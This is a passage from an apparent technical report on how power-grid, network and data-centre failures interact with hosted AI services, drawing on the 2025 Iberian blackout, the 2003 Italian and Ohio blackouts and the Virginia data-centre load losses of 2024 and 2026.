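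The survey describes four ways in which AI could help failures spread. Software links between systems may carry a bad decision further than physical links would. Automated decisions may spread a failure before people can intervene. Several operators may rely on the same compromised model. AI systems meant to protect equipment may react to one another and make a disturbance worse. In one sequence, a corrupted forecast leads to a wrong schedule for power stations, protective relays disconnect equipment, and the outage spreads. Each step is plausible, but the survey presents the sequence as a mechanism, not as an event that has happened.

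These mechanisms mostly begin with AI that makes errors while running, rather than with an outage. The survey's choice of sources reinforces this emphasis, because the survey concerns security and included accidental failures only if they also involved problems such as misuse, failed governance or the loss of operational control. A cloud AI outage that only delayed parcels would probably have been left out.

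The small number of studies is therefore weak evidence that AI outages are harmless. People who think the danger is exaggerated can point out that the Claude incidents of August had no visible effect on deliveries, payments or power, but those who fear it can reply that few firms would report such an effect, or even know which model their suppliers use. Stronger evidence of the danger would be a documented case in which an AI provider fails and deliveries, payments or power then stop at a company whose email, databases and network are still working.

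## What a long blackout does to networks, data centres and payments

The Microsoft outage began in software, but failures can also begin with the power supply. Researchers disagree about how far and how fast these spread to networks, computers and the services that use them. The best test so far is the blackout of 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Separate groups measured its effects on mobile phones, internet traffic and payments. None of them measured hosted AI, so the likely effect on it has to be inferred from what happened to the systems it depends on.

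### Ninety seconds

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes the blackout as a cascade driven by high voltage, the first of its kind in Europe, with no single cause. Lightly loaded transmission lines push voltage up. Generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing work. Spain's wind and solar plants did not adjust their absorption when the voltage changed, and its conventional plants absorbed too little. As the voltage rose, protective devices disconnected generators. Each disconnected generator stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

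The cascade began at 12:32:57, when Granada lost 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost another 727 MW, and a second after that five provinces lost a combined 928 MW. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. According to Digital Substation, the whole cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in both countries, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

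Spain had more equipment that could have absorbed reactive power, but staff switched it on by hand. About 58% of the equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding started in both countries, but it couldn't stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to push the voltage up. The simulated controller in the Polish experiment could only cut generation and demand, so it would probably have been little use here. Faster automatic voltage control might have helped.

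Restoring the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. Power returned to some places by late afternoon and to others only in the early hours of the next day. A six-hour battery could therefore last through the outage in some towns but run out hours before power returned in others.

### Mobile networks and their batteries

Phones lost service in stages. *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) uses data from the measurement company Ookla on whether phones could find a signal. Before the blackout, fewer than 0.5% of Spanish users had no service. The share rose sharply within 30 minutes, probably because small urban sites often have no room for batteries. After two hours, about 12% of users on the worst-affected network had no service.

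Losses then grew more slowly for several hours before surging again between four and eight hours after the power failed. Kehoe attributes this surge to the batteries at many large sites, which lasted four to six hours and ran out at about the same time. The worst period was between 21:00 and 22:00, when more than half of users in many regions had no signal. The afternoon slowdown looks like the plateau in the coupled-network models, but it has a simpler cause in the batteries. An operator who knew their size could have predicted when the slowdown would end.

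Battery size also seems to explain much of the difference between companies. *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) reports that the share of users in Portugal without any signal peaked at just over 16% on MEO's network, nearly 30% on NOS's, almost 70% on Vodafone's and more than 90% on DIGI's. All four faced the same blackout, which supports the view that the outcome depends on backup capacity. The comparison isn't perfect, since DIGI's network was new and concentrated in cities, where batteries are harder to install. DIGI's customers also had no service for more than a day, so Kehoe suspects that its central equipment failed as well.

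Home Wi-Fi stopped working when the power went out, so people moved to the weakened mobile network, where the surviving sites had to carry more traffic than usual. *Capacity* reports that download speeds fell by as much as 85% in parts of Spain and 90% in parts of Portugal.

Operators shed load by switching off 5G, giving priority to calls and texts, and reducing transmitting power where few people needed it. Kehoe says a typical high-capacity 5G radio draws two to three times as much power as a basic 4G one. If a site runs one of each and the 5G radio draws twice as much, switching it off cuts the radios' load to a third. Ignoring the site's other equipment, a two-hour battery would then last six hours. Switching off 5G also reduces capacity at a time when more people want to use the network.

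A signal also doesn't guarantee a usable connection. Ookla's measure would still count a phone as served if it could connect to an overloaded 2G site. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a presentation from the Madrid internet exchange ESpanix, gives rough figures of two hours for mobile data and four for calls. The two-hour figure is probably the better guide for hosted AI, which needs data.

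### Data centres and the problem of fuel

Data centres can run on backup power for much longer than mobile sites because their generators use stored fuel. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how internet sites depend on the grid, cites an industry standard that requires 12 hours of fuel at design load, the highest load a site is built to carry. Microsoft says it stores up to 48 hours' worth. A Spanish site with only the 12-hour minimum, running at design load without fuel deliveries, could have lost power four hours before the grid was fully restored.

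Most of the main data centres kept running. Sites rarely run at their full design load, so their fuel lasts longer, and some got their power back before the grid fully recovered. A data centre full of busy AI processors might run closer to its design load and use up its fuel sooner.

Fuel deliveries were a weak backup because the blackout disrupted them too. Filling stations couldn't operate and the roads were jammed, so tankers couldn't reach empty generators. Beck Peccoz describes a small Madrid data centre with a single generator, where people took fuel from employees' cars. The centre had 20 minutes of fuel left when the power returned. A public water company needed a police escort to get its tanker through the traffic. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*, one telecom operator had to ask Portugal's civil protection authorities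 for help refuelling.

ESpanix had a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because nobody it needed to call had a working phone. One of the exchange's members still had a connection between two of its sites, so its staff communicated through their routers' management ports. ESpanix has since changed its emergency plan so that a senior executive goes to the data centre in a power failure, and staff communicate through the customer website if the phones fail.

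### What internet traffic showed

An internet exchange is where networks pass traffic to one another. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study of four large exchanges in Spain and Portugal by the University of Kassel and the exchange company DE-CIX. Traffic at the exchanges fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, to levels normally seen at night. emergenCITY, the research centre involved, adds that traffic from content delivery networks, which store copies of popular material close to users, held up relatively well, as did international traffic passing through the region. Gaming and business traffic almost disappeared.

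Converge Digest reports that DE-CIX's Madrid exchange carried about a quarter of its usual traffic during the Iberian power outage, although all its equipment kept working. *Lunes Sin Luz* (Madory, 2025) found that traffic fell 68% in Spain and 74% in Portugal, while the number of routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach a destination, dipped only slightly and later in the day. *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage* (Aben and de Kock, 2025) also found no significant change in the monitored connections between networks. A provider's router can keep announcing routes to a district even when none of the homes there have power.

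Hours into the blackout, backup diesel generators at a large data centre began to fail and parts of the building lost power. Beck Peccoz mentions one notable exception among the main data centres, which may be the same site. Hohlfeld found that this partial failure disrupted global internet routing more than the loss of the whole Iberian grid had. This is probably because home users went offline without changing any routes, whereas the data centre's routers dropped their connections and forced other networks to find new paths. The comparison is only about route stability, and far more people lost service in the original blackout. The incident also shows that a data centre can lose power well before its fuel should run out, as Google's did in the London outage of 20 October 2026, when its emergency generators failed to start.

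Some countries lost service while their own power stayed on. Morocco's mobile sites worked normally, but several of its operators sent most of their international traffic through Spain. According to Kehoe, popular websites took over 20% longer to load in Morocco than a week earlier. Operators with additional cables to France or Italy had less trouble. Madory found that Orange Maroc lost all its usual transit suppliers and briefly relied on a Moroccan rival, and that an Angolan company more than 5,000 km away lost a Portuguese supplier.

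The satellite internet service Starlink shows how a backup outside the affected area can work. When traffic through its Madrid ground site fell nearly six hours into the blackout, Starlink moved Spanish customers to sites in London and Milan. Madory confirmed that customers who could power their dishes kept their service.

### Payments without shops

Card payments more than halved even though the central systems that process them stayed up. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025) compares the day with Monday 7 April, when activity up to noon had been similar. There were about 55% fewer card transactions on the day of the blackout. From noon to midnight, people spent about €340 million by card, compared with €757 million on 7 April.

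In-person payments at small shops fell by more than 80% at the worst moments. Sales at large shops barely dropped in the early afternoon but weakened later. Large shops were more likely to have generators, and some could accept cards without a network connection. Card terminals were rarely the problem, since their batteries last about a day in normal use. Many small shops had closed because a shop often can't sell anything without lights, scales or a till.

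Online shopping was down throughout the blackout, partly because some retailers' servers had lost power. Fewer than 4% of cash machines had backup power, and even those needed a network connection. Cash withdrawals still fell by only 34% over the day, presumably because that figure includes withdrawals made before 12:33 and after power returned. Payments through Bizum, a Spanish service for sending money by phone, fell by 75%. Customers need their own connection to use Bizum, whereas a card payment can use the shop's.

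The systems behind these payments mostly kept running. Card processors and the main banks' mobile services had their own power, and the national clearing system worked without interruption, though with some delays. The eurozone's main settlement platforms were in Italy and Germany, outside the blackout. The instant-transfer system had trouble late in the afternoon, when its main and alternative communication suppliers had problems at the same time. A second supplier helps when the fault is at one company, but both suppliers may depend on the same failing grid.

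In many areas, connections took up to two hours longer to return than the electricity. Cash withdrawals were more than double their normal level on each of the next two days, and Bizum payments were 78% and 132% above normal. Card payments rose by only 9% and 33%, which did not make up for the loss, because people do not make up for some missed purchases, such as restaurant lunches.

Cremades and colleagues conclude that card payments fell mainly because the purchases themselves couldn't take place. Their data aren't broken down by region, so they can't match each loss to a local power cut or a failed mobile site. But the gap between large and small shops supports their conclusion, because both relied on the same central systems.

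### Why the edge failed first

The equipment closest to users failed first because there is so much of it to protect. One generator at an exchange can protect connections for millions of people, but protecting their home routers would take a battery in every home. A mobile network has thousands of sites, many on rooftops with little space for backup power. The table combines figures from Cremades and colleagues, Kehoe, and Shreedhar and colleagues.

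| Component | Usual backup autonomy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet router | None | Stopped at once |
| Small urban mobile site | Little or none | Many stopped within 30 minutes |
| Cash machine | 10 to 20 minutes, enough to shut down safely | Most stopped |
| Large mobile site | Probably 4 to 6 hours | Many stopped by evening |
| Card terminal | About 24 hours in normal use | Kept working, but many shops closed |
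| Data centre or exchange | At least 12 hours under the industry standard | Most kept working |

If a request needs every link in a chain and no link gets its power back, the request can succeed only until the first backup runs out:

*T* = min(*B*₁, *B*₂, …, *B*ₙ),

where each *B* is the backup autonomy of one link. Suppose a laptop has eight hours of battery, the mobile site it uses has four and the data centre has twelve. The user can reach the AI model for four hours. Increasing the data centre's fuel to 48 hours would add nothing for this user, but two more hours of battery at the mobile site would add two hours of service.

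A data centre's fuel matters more to customers with their own backup power and protected connection, such as a hospital. It also matters to users abroad who still have power. The value of an extra hour of backup therefore differs from link to link, depending on who can still use the service.

### From substations to exchanges

Shreedhar and colleagues studied which internet exchanges could go offline in European grid failures other than the Iberian one. They mapped 20,085 high-voltage substations and 552 buildings that host 275 exchanges. Power companies rarely publish which substation supplies a building, so the researchers linked each building to the three nearest substations within 15 km. For 58 of the 61 Dutch buildings they could check, the correct substation was among the three.

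Many exchanges operate from several buildings, and many buildings host several exchanges. The study therefore counts presences, where one presence is one exchange in one building. A building loses power in the model only if all its candidate substations do, and the size of an outage is

(presences in buildings without power) / (all presences).

The buildings had 984 candidate substations between them, but many depended on the same ones. When the researchers removed the substations shared by the most buildings first, half of all presences lost power after 159 removals, or 16.2% of the total. When they removed substations at random, they had to remove about 79% to reach the same point. Much of that gap comes from the removal order and the three-substation rule, so the researchers also tested altered maps. When they shuffled the exchanges among the buildings, they had to remove 33.6%, which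 suggests that the busiest buildings do share substations. The exact figure of 16.2% is less certain because many substations were tied, and the researchers removed those serving the most presences first. When they broke ties at random, the figure was between 21% and 28%.

#### When the grid splits

A grid failure can affect many more buildings than those supplied by the first substations to fail. Shreedhar and colleagues removed the 5% of substations that lay on the largest number of shortest paths through the main European grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1% of presences, but it split the grid into 646 islands. How many more presences lost power depended on which islands could keep themselves running.

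When a grid splits, the separated parts sometimes keep power and sometimes lose it. In 2006 the continental grid broke into three islands, and all of them kept power after shedding some load. Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025 separated from the rest and lost power. In one version of the model, therefore, only the largest island keeps power, and 51.7% of presences lose it. In another, an island keeps power if its power stations could supply enough of its demand, and between 8.8% and 14.6% of presences lose power, depending on how much load the island can shed.

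This result is uncertain, as its wide range suggests. Neither version of the model calculates power flows or frequency. The version based on power stations would have wrongly predicted that Italy kept its power in 2003, because it counts what the stations could produce. That night they were producing only about three-quarters of what Italy was using. The model also assumes severe initial damage. On the researchers' map, 5% of the main grid is nearly a thousand substations, whereas the 2006 split began when an operator switched off one double line. The model can show that a split can do far more harm than the first failures, but it is less reliable for estimating how likely such a split is.

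#### The twelve-hour step

An exchange that loses grid power goes offline only if the blackout outlasts its backup power. If every building had exactly 12 hours of fuel, the severe split would have no effect for 12 hours, and then 51.7% of presences would go offline at once. If a quarter of the buildings had 48 hours of fuel instead, a 16-hour blackout would take 38.6% offline. If half had only short-lived batteries, even a two-hour blackout would take about a quarter offline. Operators don't publish their fuel stocks, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest to reality.

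The researchers tested the rule on the Iberian blackout. Assuming every site had 12 hours of fuel, the rule predicted that all 13 exchanges operating only in Spain would go offline before the grid was fully restored. But eight operators kept their data centres in the region running, so the rule overestimated equipment failures. It also underestimated the loss of traffic, predicting none in the first 12 hours, whereas traffic collapsed within minutes. The model includes buildings and substations but leaves out homes, shops and mobile sites, where most of the early damage occurred.

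#### Where the traffic goes

If an exchange does go offline, networks try to reroute their traffic. To see where it would go, Shreedhar and colleagues used a research network with 32 sites around the world. They stopped announcing an internet address range from one site at a time and recorded which sites then received replies from about 405,000 addresses. In the median case, 67% of a failed site's addresses moved to its four nearest neighbours. For sites on the continental European grid, more than half of these moved to another site on the same grid.

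In the severe split, Amsterdam, Paris, Warsaw and Madrid go down together. Between 7% and 40% of the addresses served by each would then turn first to another of the four. Warsaw is the worst case, because 40% of its addresses moved to Amsterdam in the experiment. Choosing the nearest backup keeps delays short but makes the backup more likely to fail at the same time.

Distance alone may not do much harm to hosted AI. After a single site failed, the median delay rose by 14 milliseconds. When sites failed one after another, starting with Amsterdam and moving outwards, a quarter of Amsterdam's addresses had at least 107 milliseconds of extra delay once London, Frankfurt and Paris had also failed. A language model that takes several seconds to answer would hardly seem slower. Because the experiment counted addresses rather than traffic, it can't show whether the distant sites would have had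 enough capacity for everyone.

#### Ten substations

Shreedhar and colleagues then asked which substations an operator should protect with extra backup, such as generators placed there in advance. Without extra backup, the worst possible loss of ten substations took 167 of 1,392 presences offline during a 16-hour blackout. Backup at ten substations chosen by their method cut the worst case to 47 (a 72% reduction), while the best simple ranking cut it to 80 (52%). Their method does better because it chooses the ten as a group and recalculates the worst case after each choice, while a ranking can pick several substations that were never at risk.

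The same approach helped less when the grid split. Protecting ten substations reduced the average loss by 35% if only the largest island survived and by 37% if survival depended on local power stations. The best substations to protect also depended on the threat. Some choices that worked well against one threat gave no protection against another. A compromise set kept 62% to 81% of the benefit.

These estimated gains are probably too high. In the model, a building loses power only if all three candidate substations fail, so protecting any one of them counts as saving the building. In the Dutch data, the nearest substation was the true supplier only 64% of the time, so an operator could protect a substation that doesn't feed the intended building. A substation also serves homes and factories, and a generator there would presumably have to supply them too unless the operator disconnected them.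 Extra fuel at the building avoids both problems, although in the model it protected fewer presences per site.

The map also omits Frankfurt's inner-city high-voltage cables, and its links between buildings and substations are untested outside the Netherlands. It covers buildings where networks meet, but AI models may run in other buildings. A cloud company may have its own high-voltage connection and far more fuel.

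### What a hosted AI service would have lost

Judging by the Iberian blackout, the main problem for a hosted AI service would have been that users couldn't reach it. Servers in Germany or Ireland would not have been affected. Servers in Madrid would probably have stayed up on generators, with a smaller risk that equipment would fail or fuel would run out. If AI requests in Spain had fallen as much as internet traffic did, about two-thirds would never have reached the servers, yet the provider could still have reported perfect uptime that day.

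Losing the AI would have made little difference to many users, such as restaurants that couldn't cook and so had no use for a forecast of that night's bookings. Any fraud model running at a card processor would probably have kept working, with fewer payments to check. Reliance on hosted AI adds most to the damage when an organisation has its own power and could otherwise carry on, but can't reach the model. Large shops, hospitals and airports were in that position if their connections failed.

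Delivery vans also carry their own power. By mid-afternoon, the firm with eighty vans might have reached only half of them. Its AI model could still have planned routes, but a partial outage can make a new plan worse than an old one. Suppose the model moves a collection from a van with a signal to one without. The first driver drops the job, the second never hears about it, and nobody collects the parcel. If the model had been unreachable, the first driver would have kept to the morning's plan and collected the parcel. The software could avoid this by cancelling the first driver's job only after the second driver's phone has confirmed the new one.

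The two dispatchers would have been a poor fallback because they need the same mobile network to reach the drivers. A second AI provider wouldn't have helped either, because it would have depended on that network too. A route plan stored on each driver's phone would have remained available, and a satellite link at the depot could have kept the office connected to the model, as long as the depot had power for the dish.

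## Whether computing failures can bring down the power grid

In Spain and Portugal, failures spread from the power grid to phones, internet traffic and shops. The coupled-network models also require failures to spread from computing back to power. If they don't, a blackout can still cut people off from hosted AI, but losing the AI doesn't make the blackout worse. People usually cite two blackouts in 2003 as evidence that computing failures can spread to the grid, and data centres in Virginia have provided a different kind of evidence since 2024.

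### Italy, 28 September 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with a map of Italy on which a single power station fails. Four internet servers lose their supply, three more lose contact with the rest of the communication network, and the power stations connected to those servers shut down. Failures continue to spread back and forth between the two networks until more than half of the system has stopped working. They attribute the real blackout to this kind of coupling but call the drawing a "cartoon". The map uses real locations, but the sequence of failures came from running the model, which assumed that each server drew its power from the nearest station.

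The official account of the blackout does not mention servers. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from the association that then represented continental Europe's grid operators, begins with a heavily loaded Swiss line that sagged and arced to a tree at 03:01. Operators tried to switch the line back on, but a protective device blocked them because the phase angles at the line's two ends were 42 degrees apart. Meanwhile, the line's power had shifted to neighbouring lines, and a second Swiss line was carrying about 110% of its capacity.

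The staff at ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, did not know that the second line could bear the overload for only about 15 minutes. At 03:11 they phoned Rome and asked for a 300 MW cut in Italian imports. The cut took effect at 03:21 but was too small. At 03:25 the second line also arced to a tree, and within about 12 seconds Italy lost its remaining lines to the European grid.

Italy had been importing 6,951 MW, a quarter of the power it was using. Automatic systems stopped pumps and disconnected some customers, which held the frequency near 49 hertz for a while. Then more generators tripped because of low frequency, overheated exhaust gas or faults in their own controls. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. According to *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004), the automatic load shedding could not cut enough demand to balance the remaining generation.

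Server failures caused by a loss of power cannot explain the first and decisive stage of the collapse, because Italy still had power when the two Swiss lines failed. Some servers without batteries may have gone down in the last two and a half minutes, when load shedding began. UCTE does not list every reason the generators tripped, but the reasons it gives are enough to explain the collapse.

Communication between people did fail that night. The planned response to losing the first line was for Italy to stop the pumps refilling its hydroelectric reservoirs. The pumps were using about 3,500 MW, more than ten times the cut that ETRANS requested. The SFOE, Switzerland's energy office, blamed the Italian operator for reacting too slowly. UCTE found the request itself inadequate, and its timeline supports this, because the overload persisted after Italy had complied. Although the blackout is the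 best-known example of dangerous coupling, UCTE recommended more connected control, with neighbouring operators exchanging more live data and installing more wide-area measurement.

It is more plausible that computing failures slowed the recovery. Restoring the main transmission grid took 13 and a half hours and more than 3,600 switching actions, and the last customers waited over 18 hours. Both times exceed the 12 hours of backup fuel in the data centre standard that Shreedhar and colleagues cite, and control rooms need working communications to direct crews and operate distant switches. UCTE instead attributes the delay to a shortage of power stations that had kept themselves running after the collapse or could start without outside power. Lost communications may have lengthened the blackout, but the claim that they caused it comes from a model.

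### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Six weeks earlier, a computing failure had contributed to a much larger blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In its final report, published in April 2004, the two governments' joint task force traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 14:14. The operators' screens did not show that the software had failed.

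Three major transmission lines then sagged into trees and failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, although none was carrying more than its rated load. The operators received no alarm for any of them. Other companies phoned about signs of trouble, but without alarms to support these reports, the operators were slow to accept that their own grid was failing. Just before 16:06 another important line overloaded and disconnected, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop. The task force judged that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed might have prevented the wider blackout.

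An automatic message alerted the company's computer staff that servers were down, and they restarted the system at 15:08. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not check them with the control room. The regional coordinator was watching the same lines, and its job included spotting problems that a single utility missed. However, it had trouble with its own software for assessing the grid and could not use it properly for most of the afternoon.

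The Ohio case is good evidence that a computing failure can help cause a blackout. Contact with trees disconnected the lines, and the failed alarm software deprived operators of about an hour in which they could have responded. The case doesn't show a feedback loop between power and computing failures, because the alarm software failed while its power supply was intact. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, found the same pattern in the Italian and North American blackouts and others, where a trivial event such as a tree contact did great damage because other things were already out of order.

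FirstEnergy's operators may have been worse off after losing their alarms than if they had never had alarm software, even though the equipment in Ohio kept running. The reasoning applied to the Polish grid would suggest they were no worse off, but it doesn't account for whether operators know their alarms are missing. Operators who know this will read the meters, phone the substations and take their neighbours' warnings seriously. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know their alarms had failed, so they had no reason to do these things until it was nearly too late.

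### Why a silent failure is worse than a crash

Trusting a quiet screen is normally reasonable. Suppose that on a hot afternoon there is a one in ten chance of losing a line in the next hour, and that the alarm software is silently dead 1% of the time. If it always raises an alarm when it is working, the chance that a line has failed after an hour without alarms is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0011,

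or about one in 900. An operator who treated every quiet hour as suspicious would nearly always be wasting time. A more reliable tool makes silence still more convincing, which is a problem on the rare day when the tool has failed.

A crash at least tells people to use the fallback. In the three-route grid, an operator who sees the AI dispatch tool fail can go back from 900 MW to 800 MW, but one who doesn't notice continues at 900 MW without protection. The time at risk each year is

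(failures per year) × (average time until someone notices and reacts).

A buyer who compares tools only by how often they fail can choose the worse one. A tool with ten visible failures a year, each handled within ten minutes, leaves the city at risk for 1.7 hours a year. A tool with one silent failure a year, which staff discover at a weekly check, leaves it at risk for 84 hours on average. If a route also fails once a year, independently of the tool, the city would have a blackout about once in 5,300 years with the first tool and once in 104 years with the second.

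Hosted AI can fail silently too. An assistant that summarises alarms may keep writing fluent reports that the grid is normal after its data feed has frozen. If it has become less accurate at ranking alarms, it could put an important one at the bottom of the list.

The simplest protection is to show the age of the data beside every answer and sound a separate alarm when the data gets too old. This catches a frozen feed but not errors in how the tool interprets the data. To catch those, engineers can regularly feed the tool a simulated line failure and check that the right alarm appears on the operator's own screen. Such a test at 14:30 would probably have exposed the problem in Ohio, whereas checking that the server had restarted did not. The test also has to run on a separate system so that it can still report a failure if the tool freezes.

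### Data centres that leave the grid together

A newer risk to the power grid comes from data centres suddenly disconnecting, which can happen without any computer failing. Large data centres each use as much electricity as a town, and when the grid voltage dips, many of them switch to their own supply within a fraction of a second. The grid then loses a large block of demand at once.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres, dropped off the grid in the part of Virginia served by the utility Dominion. The data centres' own protection systems had disconnected them, not utility equipment. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the event. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids.

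The trouble began when a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning broke and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers isolated the line and then tried to switch it back on, as they are designed to do, because most such faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The short circuits produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds and reducing the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

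How a data centre responds to a dip depends on its backup equipment:

- Battery systems take over at once and normally return the load to the grid within moments of the voltage recovering.
- Rotary systems use a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to reconnect the site to the grid by hand.
- Some sites also count dips. After typically three in a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone switches them back.

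The first three voltage dips in Virginia came within 16 seconds. At the third, data centres drawing about 1,260 MW disconnected from the grid, and they stayed off it for hours. The breakers and the dip counters each worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together. This was a common-cause failure, because the data centres reacted to the same dips rather than to one another.

When demand drops suddenly, generators briefly produce more power than customers use, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Less power also flows along the lines, which raises the voltage. In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, barely above the normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, devices that support voltage when demand is high. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous in itself.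 It was more concerned that grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station but not for the sudden loss of so much demand.

### The second wave of July 2026

Two years later, a similar fault had a larger effect. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States, reports that data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Their departure raised the voltage, and data centres using another 1,099 MW reacted to the high voltage by leaving too. Demand across PJM's area fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, or almost 4%. (The two waves add up to slightly more than this drop, perhaps because some load had already returned.)

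The second wave is the clearest documented case of a failure passing from data centres to the grid and back to other data centres. Unlike the event of 2024, it was a cascade, though a short one. Each megawatt in the first wave led to the loss of

1,099 / 2,970 ≈ 0.37

megawatts in the second. That is well below one, and the cascade stopped after a single step. The figure of 0.37 isn't a constant, though. It depends on how many data centres are near the first ones, how full the lines are, and how much extra voltage each site will accept. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and forecasts additions of up to 30 gigawatts by 2030. If many of the new sites cluster in the same area with the same settings, the number could rise.

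A sudden loss of data centres could plausibly black out a region by causing the first rise in voltage in a cascade like Spain's, but neither Virginia event came close to proving this. The risk also depends on the size of the grid. PJM belongs to an interconnection that covers most of eastern North America, so a surplus of 3.8 gigawatts changed the frequency only a little. In a separated island with 250 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the same surplus would initially raise the frequency by 0.38 hertz per second. In July 2026 the operators reduced generation and brought the balance back within its normal limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that the rules allow.

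PJM has described the danger in different ways. In August it reported no significant effect on reliability. In November, PJM (2026) wrote that these events had "posed serious threats" to the grid. Both descriptions can be fair, since a near miss does no damage, but PJM was asking for new rules in November and so had a reason to stress the danger.

NERC (2026) has written that large data centres in Virginia and Texas "responded to, and amplified, grid instability". These sites do many kinds of computing, and NERC doesn't say how much of the lost load was AI. AI matters here mainly because it is adding so much demand. It may also make it possible for a computing failure to disturb a healthy grid. If a faulty update stopped the work on tens of thousands of AI processors at once, their power use would drop within seconds. This is plausible, and NERC's *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning,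 and Operations* (2025) warns that large sites can change their demand rapidly in ordinary operation as well as after a fault.

In the Virginia events, the data centres had ample backup power, and it took over as planned. Each site protected itself with little disruption to itself, but when many did so at once they disturbed the grid they all use. This fits poorly with the view that backup capacity determines whether a failure spreads. If the disturbance had grown into a long blackout, the sites would have relied on stored fuel for days. Korkali and colleagues called their most harmful design, in which equipment stops as soon as its communications fail, unrealistic because utilities avoid building grids that way. Data centre owners, however, had followed a similar rule for voltage, which was good engineering for their own sites.

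### Rules for staying connected

The obvious remedy is ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. A data centre can ride through a dip on its batteries and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. This would prevent thousands of megawatts of demand from staying off the grid for hours after a fault that lasted a twentieth of a second. The electronics in wind and solar plants once disconnected them during minor faults too, and PJM agreed voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

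Some fixes are inexpensive. A data centre could wait for six voltage dips before disconnecting, or a utility could space out its attempts to switch a line back on so that three never fall within a minute. Spacing out the attempts would keep the line out of service for longer after a temporary fault. Reconnecting data centres also needs care, because 1,500 MW of demand returning at once would disturb the grid in the opposite direction from its loss. NERC therefore wants utilities to agree with large customers on how fast those customers may reconnect.

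In September 2025, after several events in which more than 1,000 MW of demand dropped off the grid, NERC issued an alert recommending that utilities set performance criteria for large sites, limit how much demand a single fault can remove, and install recorders fast enough to capture such events. The replies showed that most utilities lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026 NERC issued a highest-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions". These include collecting each site's backup-power settings, testing sites with a 10% change in voltage where possible, and setting up direct communication between control rooms and data centres. Utilities had to reply by August, but NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions.

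On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) says this was because voluntary timelines offered too little certainty. The first set of standards won't include ride-through requirements, which PJM expects NERC to add in 2027.

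PJM published a draft, *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (2026), in September. In November it asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency requirements that would take effect on 16 January 2027. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC also submitted a proposal to FERC in November. PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had already followed them. Texas has its own standard, and Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, writes that the first sites built to it are about to open. Cooper is also confident that the rules won't slow construction, but he runs a company that sells to this market, so that view deserves some caution.

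New sites in PJM's area would have to comply before they connect, but existing ones would have a year, so the data centres that disconnected in July 2026 could legally do so again until January 2028. Small sites may be exempt. In May, NERC's draft criteria for registering data centres started at 20 MW. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that by October the proposed standards covered only sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Eighty sites of 45 MW each would be exempt, though together they would use 3,600 MW, nearly as much load as the grid lost that July morning.

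## Whether backup capacity in the cloud fails at the same time

Ride-through rules protect the grid from data centres that disconnect together. Firms that rent computers in those data centres also need their backup to keep running when their main site fails. Cloud companies design availability zones to fail independently, but even a small correlation between failures makes a backup much less useful.

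### What a few shared failures cost

Suppose two sites are each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each site's downtime comes from causes that hit both sites at once. If *u* is the share of time each site is down and *β* is the shared fraction, both are down for

*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

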